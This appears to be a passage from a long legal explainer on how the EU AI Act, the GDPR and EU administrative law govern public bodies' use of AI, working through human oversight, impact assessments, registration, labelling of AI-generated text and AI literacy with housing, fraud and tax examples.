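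They also point out that a provider could overcorrect, for example by designing warnings that make overseers distrust correct outputs. For the fraud tool, this would mostly cost the office money, because a caseworker who wrongly dismisses a flag pays someone who should not be paid. In other settings, rejecting a correct output could injure someone or violate their rights.

A breach would be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single mistaken decision rarely shows automation bias, because a caseworker may have confirmed a wrong flag for some other reason. Recreating the work later as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. If a caseworker confirmed 60 flags in an hour, an expert could reasonably doubt that anyone had checked the files.

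Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to judge the overseer against. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment tool whose provider considers its results fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but an overseer might still judge the process fair. The overseer must apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds.

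### Ways to test compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests, from checklists to experiments with real overseers. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the fraud tool has a stop button, whether caseworkers have received training and whether anyone has told them about automation bias. This is quick and cheap, but a tool could pass every item while its overseers miss most errors. It is also hard to decide how detailed the list should be, since it could also cover caseworkers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

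In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers measured whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected them accurately. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving half the caseworkers reasons for each flag and the other half only a score. These tests measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but running them requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction.

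Testing how well caseworkers catch the fraud tool's errors takes a lot of work. If they catch 8 of 10 wrong flags, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. With one flag in five wrong, as in the office's past cases, a realistic test with 100 wrong flags would need 500 claims, which would take 250 hours at half an hour per claim. Researchers would also need claims whose correct outcomes they already know, and past investigations may contain mistakes.

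The result may not apply to another office with different staff and workloads. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of personnel. The Act would still set no pass mark, so nobody could say whether catching 80% was enough.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. They regard testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system.

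A combined approach seems most workable for public authorities. AESIA's forced-error mode could provide much of the evidence at lower cost, because the provider builds it once and each office can run it during training. But Langer and colleagues warn that without an agreed standard, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always justify its choice afterwards as the best available.

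### The unfinished oversight standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI. The guide from Spain's AESIA refers readers to Part 1 of the same series, which at the time was to cover logging, transparency and oversight. The 2026 draft of Part 1 covers only logging, according to the German standards body DIN, so readers of the guide now need Part 3 for oversight.

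The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests the draft is considerably more specific than Article 14. It has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others on how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they are overloaded and how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical barriers that stop unreviewed matches from getting through and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

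The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the Act's requirement of awareness. The clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, so they probably don't contain a detailed test procedure. The draft's three categories of oversight measures are continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. AESIA is more sceptical of checks made only after the system has acted.

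DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan to make the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, partly by having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Until the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the draft gets no presumption of compliance.

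Critics object that private organisations are writing standards with this much legal weight. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said the Commission was not doing enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her office's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with meaningfully reviewing each standard before approving it. Anjinho still made a series of suggestions to the Commission on transparency, because these standards will play a key role in carrying out EU law. Her office published the request on 27 November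 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission must now decide how hard to press CEN and CENELEC to open up their procedures.

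## What must a public body and its staff do when they use a high-risk system?

The AI Act places almost all the duties of using a high-risk system on the public body, as deployer, rather than on the individual official. Before using the system, the body must assess the risks to people's rights and register. Once the system is running, the body must assign capable people to oversee it, monitor the results and be able to explain its decisions to the people they affect.

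Suppose a city housing office buys a tool that ranks applicants for social housing. The tool scores about 200 new or updated applications a day and places each household on the waiting list. Housing officers then offer vacant flats to the households at the top. The tool is very probably high-risk under the benefits entry in Annex III, since recital 58 of the Act mentions housing assistance. It first reached the market in 2028, so the grace period for older systems does not apply.

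### User, overseer and head of the body

The housing office's staff use the tool under the city's authority, so the city is the deployer. Three roles within the office are easy to confuse.

| Role | In the housing office | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official who uses the output | The officer who offers flats to the top-ranked households | The city must support this officer's AI literacy |
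| Overseer | The clerk whom the city assigns to check rankings | The city must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and provide support |
| Head of the body | The director of the office | No separate role; the director acts for the deployer |

One employee can hold two of these roles, but someone who sees the output is an overseer only if the city assigns them that role.

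None of the three has a personal duty under Articles 14, 26 or 27. If the clerk approves a wrong ranking, the clerk has not broken the AI Act, although the city may have broken it by choosing an untrained clerk. The director controls the budgets and staffing that most of the deployer's duties depend on, but is not personally answerable for those duties under the Act. Any liability or discipline for the clerk or the director comes from other law.

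An individual can be a deployer, for example a self-employed professional who buys a high-risk tool for work. The Act's definition excludes only personal, non-professional use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). An official who uses a private chatbot account to assess applicants, against the city's instructions, might therefore count as a deployer, but the Act does not expressly address that case.

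### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using the tool, the city must assess how its use could affect fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* shows that this duty covers bodies governed by public law and private organisations that provide public services. It applies to their Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. The assessment has six parts, which for the housing tool would be:

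- how the office will use the rankings when it allocates flats
- how long and how often it will use the tool
- which groups the tool is likely to affect
- what specific harm those groups could suffer, such as a low rank for families whose informal tenancies leave no records
- how the office will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The city must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, deployers may be exempt from this step when an authority has allowed a system onto the market under the emergency procedure in Article 46(1). Otherwise, the results sent to the regulator would include a plan for one clerk to check 200 rankings a day.

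The European Commission's questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced it on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. In the meantime, *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the non-profit legal centre ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase process tailored to public authorities.

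Most public bodies with a high-risk tool will also have to do a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The EU's 2026 amendments reduced the overlap by letting a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment, or copy them in, instead of writing them twice. The deployer must still cover risks that have little to do with data, such as a family losing its place in the queue.

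Article 27 does not require anyone to approve the assessment, and it sets no level of risk at which the city must abandon the tool. A city could describe a serious risk accurately, submit the form and start using the tool. The regulator would at least know about the risk, and the city would find it hard to claim later that nobody had foreseen it. The city must also update the assessment if something in it changes, for example if the office halves the number of clerks.

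### Registration

Article 49 requires public authorities to register themselves in an EU database, select the system and register their use of it before they start using it. Under Article 26(8), they must also check that the provider has registered the system. If the provider has not, they may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor.

The city's entry must include a summary of the impact assessment's findings. The database is public, so a tenants' association could read that summary and compare it with what the office does. But entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section and don't include the summary. Outsiders will therefore learn less about an asylum office's tools than about a housing office's, although an error may do more harm to an asylum seeker.

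The 2026 amendments shortened the form that providers fill in for systems exempt under the filter, but did not change what public authorities must register about their own use of high-risk systems.

### Following the instructions and choosing overseers

Article 26(1) requires the city to take technical and organisational measures so that its staff use the tool according to the provider's instructions. The instructions are therefore legally binding on the office. If they prohibit ranking households with incomplete records, an officer who ranks them anyway puts the city in breach.

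The city must also ensure that the data it feeds into the tool is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data. For example, an office that uploads three-year-old income figures cannot blame the provider for the resulting rankings.

The Act does not define the competence, training, authority and support that overseers must have under Article 26(2). Under Recital 91, competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. This is stricter than the general literacy duty. Since the 2026 amendments, that duty does not require an organisation to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

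The deployer may organise its own staff and resources as it chooses when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The city may use one overseer or split the work among several, as long as the arrangement satisfies paragraph 2.

### A junior clerk and 200 rankings a day

Suppose the housing office assigns one junior clerk to review all 200 rankings. The clerk joined six months ago, has watched a one-hour video about the tool and needs a manager's signature to change a rank.

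Competence is the easiest of these problems to fix. The Act does not require seniority, and a junior clerk can learn the allocation rules and the tool's known weaknesses. One video is unlikely to be enough, because the clerk would need practice on realistic applications and a forced-error test like the one AESIA suggests.

The clerk has less authority in practice than on paper. A second signature can be a reasonable safeguard, particularly where bribery or favouritism is a risk, but if every change has to wait for a busy manager, the clerk can only propose changes. The office could let the clerk freeze a disputed ranking immediately, so that nobody offers a flat based on it until the manager decides. The clerk is also unlikely to have the power to stop the tool for the whole office, so the city should assign that part of oversight to someone who does.

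Time is the hardest problem. In a seven-hour day without interruptions, the clerk has 2.1 minutes for each of the 200 rankings. Suppose the clerk needs 15 minutes to read an application, compare it with the records and judge whether the score makes sense. The clerk can then check 28 rankings a day. Checking all 200 would take 50 hours, or about eight clerks working for a day. Article 26(2) does not mention time, but an overseer without enough time to do the task lacks "the necessary support".

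As described, the arrangement probably breaches Article 26(2). The city could hire more clerks or ask this one to review fewer cases. The Act does not generally require a person to confirm every output, so checking a selection can be lawful if the provider's instructions allow it. If the instructions require a review of each ranking, the office needs about eight clerks or a different tool.

Households near the top are the obvious ones to check, because a small change in their scores decides who gets the next flat. But if the clerk checks only those, a family that the tool wrongly placed 180th will never come up for review, and no officer will see its file either. Some of the 28 checks should therefore be random. If 10 of the 200 rankings are wrong, even 28 random checks will find only one or two of them on average. That can be enough to show the clerk that the tool has a problem, but it will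 not protect most of the families affected.

The office should also record how it reached its decision. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that teams often assume an organisational chart proves compliance. A chart would show the clerk's post and whom the clerk reports to. Training results, the clerk's written powers and the daily caseload would be much better evidence.

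### Monitoring, suspension and incidents

The city must monitor the tool during use, according to the provider's instructions. For a ranking tool, this means looking at patterns as well as single files, for instance whether large families have ranked lower since the last software update.

Article 26(5) covers two kinds of problem, and the first is a risk. If the city has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The city does not need proof of harm before it acts. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's 2024 summary, also treats suspension as compulsory.

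The second is a serious incident, which the city must report immediately, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the city found that the tool had ranked families lower because of their ethnic origin, it would probably have to report this as a serious incident, because EU law prohibits racial discrimination in access to housing. It probably would not have to report a wrong rank caused by a typing error in one family's income.

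The clerk who oversees the tool will probably notice either problem first, but the city has the duty to report it. The clerk therefore needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the power to suspend the tool. Otherwise the warning may sit in a manager's inbox for a week while officers keep using the tool to offer flats.

The city must keep the tool's automatically generated logs that are under its control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A family may wait years for social housing and challenge its rank late, so the office has good reason to keep logs for longer than six months, within the limits of data protection law. If the logs are on the provider's servers, the city should secure access to them in the contract.

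### Telling people and explaining decisions

Deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty applies even if an officer takes every final decision. According to recital 93, the notice should cover the tool's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. For law enforcement, separate data protection rules determine what the authority has to disclose.

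Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

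A useful explanation to a rejected applicant might be that the tool gave the family a low score because tax records showed a higher income than the application, and that the officer relied on the score without checking the difference. The family would then know what to correct. An office with poor oversight may be uncomfortable giving such explanations, because they would reveal that no one had checked the file.

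Article 86 gives no right to a different outcome, it does not cover critical infrastructure, and other EU or national law can restrict it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It is also harder to apply to a ranking, because the family in 180th place may never receive a decision. Going years without an offer arguably affects the family as much as a refusal does, but an office could argue that there is no decision to explain.

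### Duties outside the postponed sections

Articles 49 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 26 and 27, while Article 49 is in Section 5 and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

In practice, they probably have no effect yet. Both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The timing of Article 73, on providers' incident reports, supports this reading. It is also in Chapter IX, but Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, says in its notice on the Commission's draft guidance that serious incident reporting for Annex III systems starts on 2 December 2027. An applicant who demanded an Article 86 explanation today would therefore have a weak case, though only the Court of Justice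 could finally rule it out.

### Who checks the public body

National market surveillance authorities supervise most public deployers. They can demand information, order corrective action and recall a system, which under the Act includes disabling it or taking it out of service. Anyone with grounds to believe that a public body has broken the Act can complain to these authorities under Article 85.

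The 2026 amendments can split supervision of one case between two authorities. If a company builds the housing tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over the company, while the national authority still supervises the city. If the national authority suspects a fault in the tool, it must ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to announce whether it will act. Throughout that time, the city still has its own duty to suspend a risky tool.

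An equality body that wants to investigate discrimination in the rankings now asks the market surveillance authority for the documentation the Act requires. The authority must get it from the city or the provider if necessary. The equality body can still ask the city directly if other laws give it that power.

How much these duties achieve depends on the oversight authorities' resources. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, has called for these authorities to have sufficient funding, staff and technical support. An authority with few technical staff might receive hundreds of impact assessments and not read them closely.

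### Whether a public body can be fined

A company that breaches its duties under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99(8), each Member State decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. A city could therefore be fined in one country for a failure of oversight that would lead only to a warning or an order in another.

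The GDPR also let Member States decide whether to fine public authorities, and Germany exempted them in section 43(3) of its Federal Data Protection Act. One argument for an exemption is that a fine on a city takes money from the taxpayers the rules protect. But a private landlord that performs a public service might then be fined for conduct that a city would not be fined for, and the director of a public office would have one less reason to pay for more clerks. A country that exempts its public bodies needs authorities willing to order an office to stop using a system, because such an order affects the office whether or not it can be fined.

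The €15 million ceiling on fines applies to a list of provisions that includes Article 26 but not Article 27. Member States must still provide penalties for a missing Article 27 impact assessment, because Article 99(1) requires penalties for any infringement. They have more freedom to decide how severe those penalties are.

### EU institutions

Under Article 74(9), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. If the European Central Bank used a high-risk tool to select job applicants, for example, the EDPS would supervise that use. The 2026 amendments confirm that the AI Office's new powers do not cover systems that EU institutions use.

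Member States' choices don't affect EU institutions and agencies, because Article 100 lets the EDPS fine them directly. The maximum fine is €1.5 million for using a prohibited AI practice and €750,000 for other breaches, including poor oversight. Before imposing a fine, the EDPS must give the institution a chance to respond. The fine must not impair the institution's effective operation, and the money goes into the general EU budget. For an agency funded from that budget, the published finding may do more harm than the fine.

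## Which rules apply to analysis that is not high-risk?

Article 14 does not apply to analysis outside Annex III, but other EU rules do. A ministry that publishes text drafted by a chatbot may have to label it. The ministry must also support its staff's AI literacy, whatever they use AI for. If the analysis feeds into a decision, data protection law and administrative law can require a person to do part of the work.

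The table ranks these rules by how directly they bind a public body that uses AI for analysis.

| Rule | When it applies | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | The body publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest | An order or, where national law allows it, a fine |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Its staff use any AI system | Supervision; the Act sets no specific fine |
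| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with serious effects on a person is fully automated | An unlawful decision, and possibly compensation |
| Duties of care and reasons | The body takes a decision or adopts a law | A court can annul the decision or law |
| AI Act, Article 95 | The body chooses to follow a code of conduct | Nothing under the Act |
| Council of Europe convention | The treaty is in force and binds the state or the EU | Scrutiny by the other parties |

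### Labelling published text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if the text has had human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. They are also exempt if the law authorises the use for fighting crime.

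The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the main aid to interpreting this rule. When the Commission approved their content on 20 July, it said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission now describes them as adopted on its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

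The European Commission defines "matters of public interest" to include public administration and any economic or financial development that may be a subject of public debate, so most of what a ministry publishes would qualify. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay.

As with the high-risk duties, the labelling duty falls on the public body and not on the official who drafted the text.

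The Act's research exemption covers only AI systems that their makers built and released solely for scientific work. An ordinary commercial chatbot does not qualify, so a ministry's research department that uses one is unlikely to be exempt, even if it calls its work research.

### How much review is enough

Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. The European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice.

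A person must do the review, so a ministry that has one AI system check another's draft still needs someone to examine the result. A spelling check or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content does not count as review, and having an editorial policy is not enough.

The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants the public to be able to find their identity and contact details easily, but a job title can replace a name. For a ministry, naming the responsible department in the imprint would probably be enough.

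In one of the Commission's examples, a meteorological institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label it, unless the review exception applies. In another, AI-generated safety warnings need no label if a public official approves them before they go out and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for them. The official's approval presumably must include checking the facts, because a cursory approval does not count. The Commission makes no allowance for urgency, so an agency that has no time to check a warning should label it.

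Article 50(4) gives public bodies a reason to review AI-generated text but does not require it. A ministry can lawfully publish an unchecked chapter if it clearly labels it as AI-generated, though the chapter may still contain errors. A reviewed AI draft needs no label, so readers cannot assume that people wrote an unlabelled text.

A body can show that it complies by signing the voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, which the Commission published in June 2026. Supervisors will then concentrate on whether it follows the code. Bodies that do not sign may get more requests for information and must explain their own measures. Signing gives no presumption of conformity (Omnibus, recital 41). Whether or not it signs, the ministry would do well to record who reviewed a text and what they checked.

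### A risk report, a memo and a polished draft

Suppose the housing ministry publishes a yearly report on risks in the rental market, and a chatbot drafts the chapter on evictions. The ministry must label the chapter as AI-generated or have someone review it properly. If the chapter makes 60 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check against the data, the fact-checking alone takes five hours. A head of unit who signs off the chapter 20 minutes after receiving it has probably not reviewed it, unless colleagues have already checked the claims.

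If a machine-learning model forecasts evictions but economists write the chapter themselves, Article 50(4) does not require the ministry to disclose that a model did the analysis, because the article covers generated text. It is less clear whether the ministry must label long tables of forecasts. The European Commission's definition of text, written for a related rule on machine-readable marking, includes sequences of numbers that people can read and interpret. But the Commission excludes short sequences from that rule, so a single forecast is unlikely to need a label.

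If people write the whole report and a chatbot writes the summary for the website, the summary can still need a label. The Commission's example is an AI-generated summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision.

A ministry that outsources analysis remains the deployer if the contractor operates an AI system on its behalf and under its control. But a ministry that only commissions a text, without deciding whether or how the contractor uses AI, is not a deployer, so it could publish a consultant's AI-written report without having a labelling duty. The consultant would have that duty, and would need the ministry's help to make the label visible to readers. A contract that requires the consultant to disclose and review AI-generated text would avoid this problem.

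The ministry's internal brief on rent control needs no label because the ministry does not publish it. The Commission lists organisation-internal texts and professional correspondence as examples of unpublished text. The exclusion depends on how many people can read the brief, not its influence, so a minister could base a national policy on an unreviewed chatbot summary without Article 50(4) applying.

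That can change if the ministry later puts the brief on its website. The Commission says that text generated before August 2026 needs a label if a deployer publishes it after that date, so publication triggers the requirement. Sending the brief to one journalist who requests it under a freedom of information law probably does not count as publishing it. Posting it on a public disclosure portal might, although the ministry could argue that it was releasing a record rather than informing the public about rent control.

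The third case is a report that an official writes and a chatbot polishes. Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI output in machine-readable form, has an exception for standard editing. The European Commission applies this exception to spelling, grammar and minor stylistic changes that do not affect the meaning. Summaries and rewrites that alter style, structure and meaning are not exempt.

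Article 50(4) has no such exception, though a text with corrected commas is arguably not "manipulated", and requiring a label for it would be odd. The Commission lists AI translation among the minor changes under Article 50(2), but under Article 50(4) it describes a translated article as exempt because a person has reviewed the translation. This suggests that a change can be minor under Article 50(2) and still require a label under Article 50(4), so a ministry that publishes AI translations without checking them may need to label them.

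Officials should finish any AI polishing before they sign off on a text, because a substantive change by AI after the review voids the exception to labelling, even if the review was thorough. For example, if a chatbot changes "evictions may rise" to "evictions will rise" after the head of unit has approved the text, the ministry has to review it again or label it.

### AI literacy

Article 4 has the widest scope of these rules because it applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in any risk tier. It covers both the housing official who uses a chatbot and contractors who operate AI systems for the ministry.

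The duty became weaker in July 2026. Before then, organisations had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", a phrase explained in the European Commission's questions and answers, *AI Literacy*. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and must take into account what their staff already know, the context in which they will use the system and the people it will affect. EU lawmakers justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller enterprises, although the weaker duty also applies to a ministry with thousands of staff.

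A ministry that does nothing would breach the new version, but the minimum it must do is less clear. An hour-long video might count as a measure, even if officials who watched it still didn't know that a chatbot can invent a source. The context requirement gives a supervisor some basis for asking for more. For example, economists who use AI to summarise research need to know about invented citations and omitted studies, while staff who only transcribe meetings need to know that the software can get names wrong.

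The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. It already keeps a repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives, but its page *AI talent, skills and literacy* warns that copying them does not automatically create a presumption of compliance. The think tank interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. It says that employers' courses concentrate on productivity rather than on the risks the Act addresses. Its criticism refers to the stricter wording of Article 4, under which organisations had to reach a sufficient level of literacy, but ministries still have little evidence to help them choose a course.

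National market surveillance authorities supervise the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Their enforcement powers were due to start on 3 August 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) explains that Member States may set their own penalties, and that the Commission expects authorities to consider poor literacy when an organisation breaches another part of the Act. This probably means that nobody will examine a ministry's training until something else has gone wrong.

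### Decisions that no person really takes

The GDPR applies whenever officials process personal data with AI, whatever the system's risk tier under the AI Act. Most of its rules concern how officials handle the data, but Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

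A tax authority might use a model to score individuals' requests to have a tax debt written off. The Commission's draft classification guidelines exclude tax remission from the benefits entry in Annex III, so the model is probably not high-risk. But if the system refuses low-scoring requests by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because a refusal leaves the person legally liable for the debt.

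There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when the person explicitly consents. A public authority will usually need an authorising law. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows fully automated administrative decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Writing off a debt because of hardship normally involves judgement, so a German authority could seldom automate it on that basis.

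Adding a clerk who approves every refusal does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who sees only the score before approving a refusal would not meet that standard. Article 22 can therefore require genuine human judgement for a system that is not subject to Article 14.

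In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice went further and held that a score can itself be a decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which would not tell her how it had weighted the information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The woman would then be unable to use the rules on automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank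 would usually be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

The judgment concerned contracts, but the same gap could arise between two public bodies. Suppose the tax authority's central office calculates the remission scores and local offices refuse 98 of every 100 low-scoring requests. The central office may be taking automated decisions, even though a local clerk signs each refusal. If so, it would need a law that authorises the scoring.

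The Court did not specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A refusal rate of 98% is some evidence of strong reliance, but careful clerks would also refuse most low-scoring requests if the score were very accurate. The authority would find the rate hard to explain if its files contained only the score. It would have a better defence if they showed that clerks examined each applicant's circumstances and had their own reasons for refusing.

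People subject to automated decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court held that the organisation must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in a way the person can understand, and that supplying a complex formula is not enough.

EU institutions follow a separate data protection law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725. Its Article 24 is almost identical to Article 22 of the GDPR and binds, for example, an EU agency that screens job applicants. Police and prosecutors have their own rule in Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680.

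In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, but the EU has not yet adopted the change. The proposal is part of a package separate from the law that amended the AI Act. The new text would list when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This clarification would matter more to banks than to tax authorities, which seldom rely on the contract exception.

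The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with Parliament come next. On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. Until a new law takes effect, the existing text and the *SCHUFA* judgment apply.

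Article 22 of the GDPR offers little protection in policy analysis. It does not apply to the rent control brief, because the brief concerns no particular person and is not a decision. If officials paste tenants' letters into the chatbot to write the brief, the rest of the GDPR still governs what they do with the letters.

### Examining the case and giving reasons

Administrative law has a wider scope, because it also protects companies and can apply when an authority makes general policy. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. An institution must hear people before it takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and it must give reasons for its decisions.

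Article 41 binds only EU institutions, bodies and agencies. National authorities have similar duties under general principles of EU law when they apply EU law, and under their own administrative law in other cases.

The leading case on careful examination is *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), from 1991. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty. EU law allowed this only if no Community manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused the exemption after consulting a group of experts, who considered a Dutch-made microscope equivalent.

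The Commission told the Court that it always followed the group's opinion because it had no other source of information. The Court found nothing to show that the experts knew the scientific fields involved well enough, or had taken advice from people who did. The university had no chance to put its case to the group, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons for its decision. The Court declared the decision invalid. It held that an institution with discretion must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, let the person concerned make their views known, and give adequate reasons.

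An institution that always follows an AI model because it has no other basis for its decisions would be in much the same position as the Commission in that case. The judgment does not prevent institutions from relying on outside expertise, but they need grounds to believe the source is competent on the question, and they remain responsible for examining the case.

Suppose an EU agency uses a language model to compare companies' grant applications with the published criteria. This use is outside Annex III because the applicants are companies. The model's output lists one company as having no suitable laboratory. The official must check the application before relying on this, because the laboratory may appear in an annex to the application that the model missed. If it does, a refusal for lack of a laboratory would be based on a factual error, even if the refusal letter explained the reason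 clearly.

The letter must then give a reason the company can understand and challenge. "The application names no laboratory with the equipment required under criterion 4" identifies what was wrong, and a court can check it against the file, whereas "The application scored 61 out of 100" does not identify the problem. To meet this duty, the agency generally does not have to explain how the language model works, as long as the official has verified the reason and actually relied on it.

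A chatbot can also make it easy to produce reasons that played no part in a decision. An official might reject an application because of a low score and then ask the chatbot to write a persuasive justification. EU case law requires an institution to disclose its own reasoning clearly. A justification written afterwards could describe the application accurately and still misrepresent why the agency refused it. An official who cannot find a reason in the file to support the score should not rely on it.

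Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, including general measures, to state the reasons they are based on. Courts give lawmakers wide discretion over economic policy, but they can check whether lawmakers considered the relevant facts. In 2006, the Court of Justice annulled new EU rules on support for cotton farming in *Spain v Council* (C-310/04) because the Council could not show that it had taken all the relevant factors into account. The Commission's study of how profitable cotton would be under the new scheme had left out certain labour costs, including the work of farmers and their families.

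People made that omission, but a language model summarising cost data could easily make a similar one. If nobody noticed, the resulting law would be open to the same challenge. A court reviews the law, not the brief behind it, so a challenge can come only after the law exists, and only from someone with the right to sue. If the minister reads the rent control brief and decides to do nothing, there will usually be no act to challenge. For that kind of analysis, an institution's own staff rules may be the only ones that require anyone to check the output.

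### Voluntary codes

Article 95 of the AI Act requires the AI Office and Member States to encourage codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. An organisation can use such a code to voluntarily apply some or all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Article 95 has applied since August 2026, but it does not require ministries to adopt a code.

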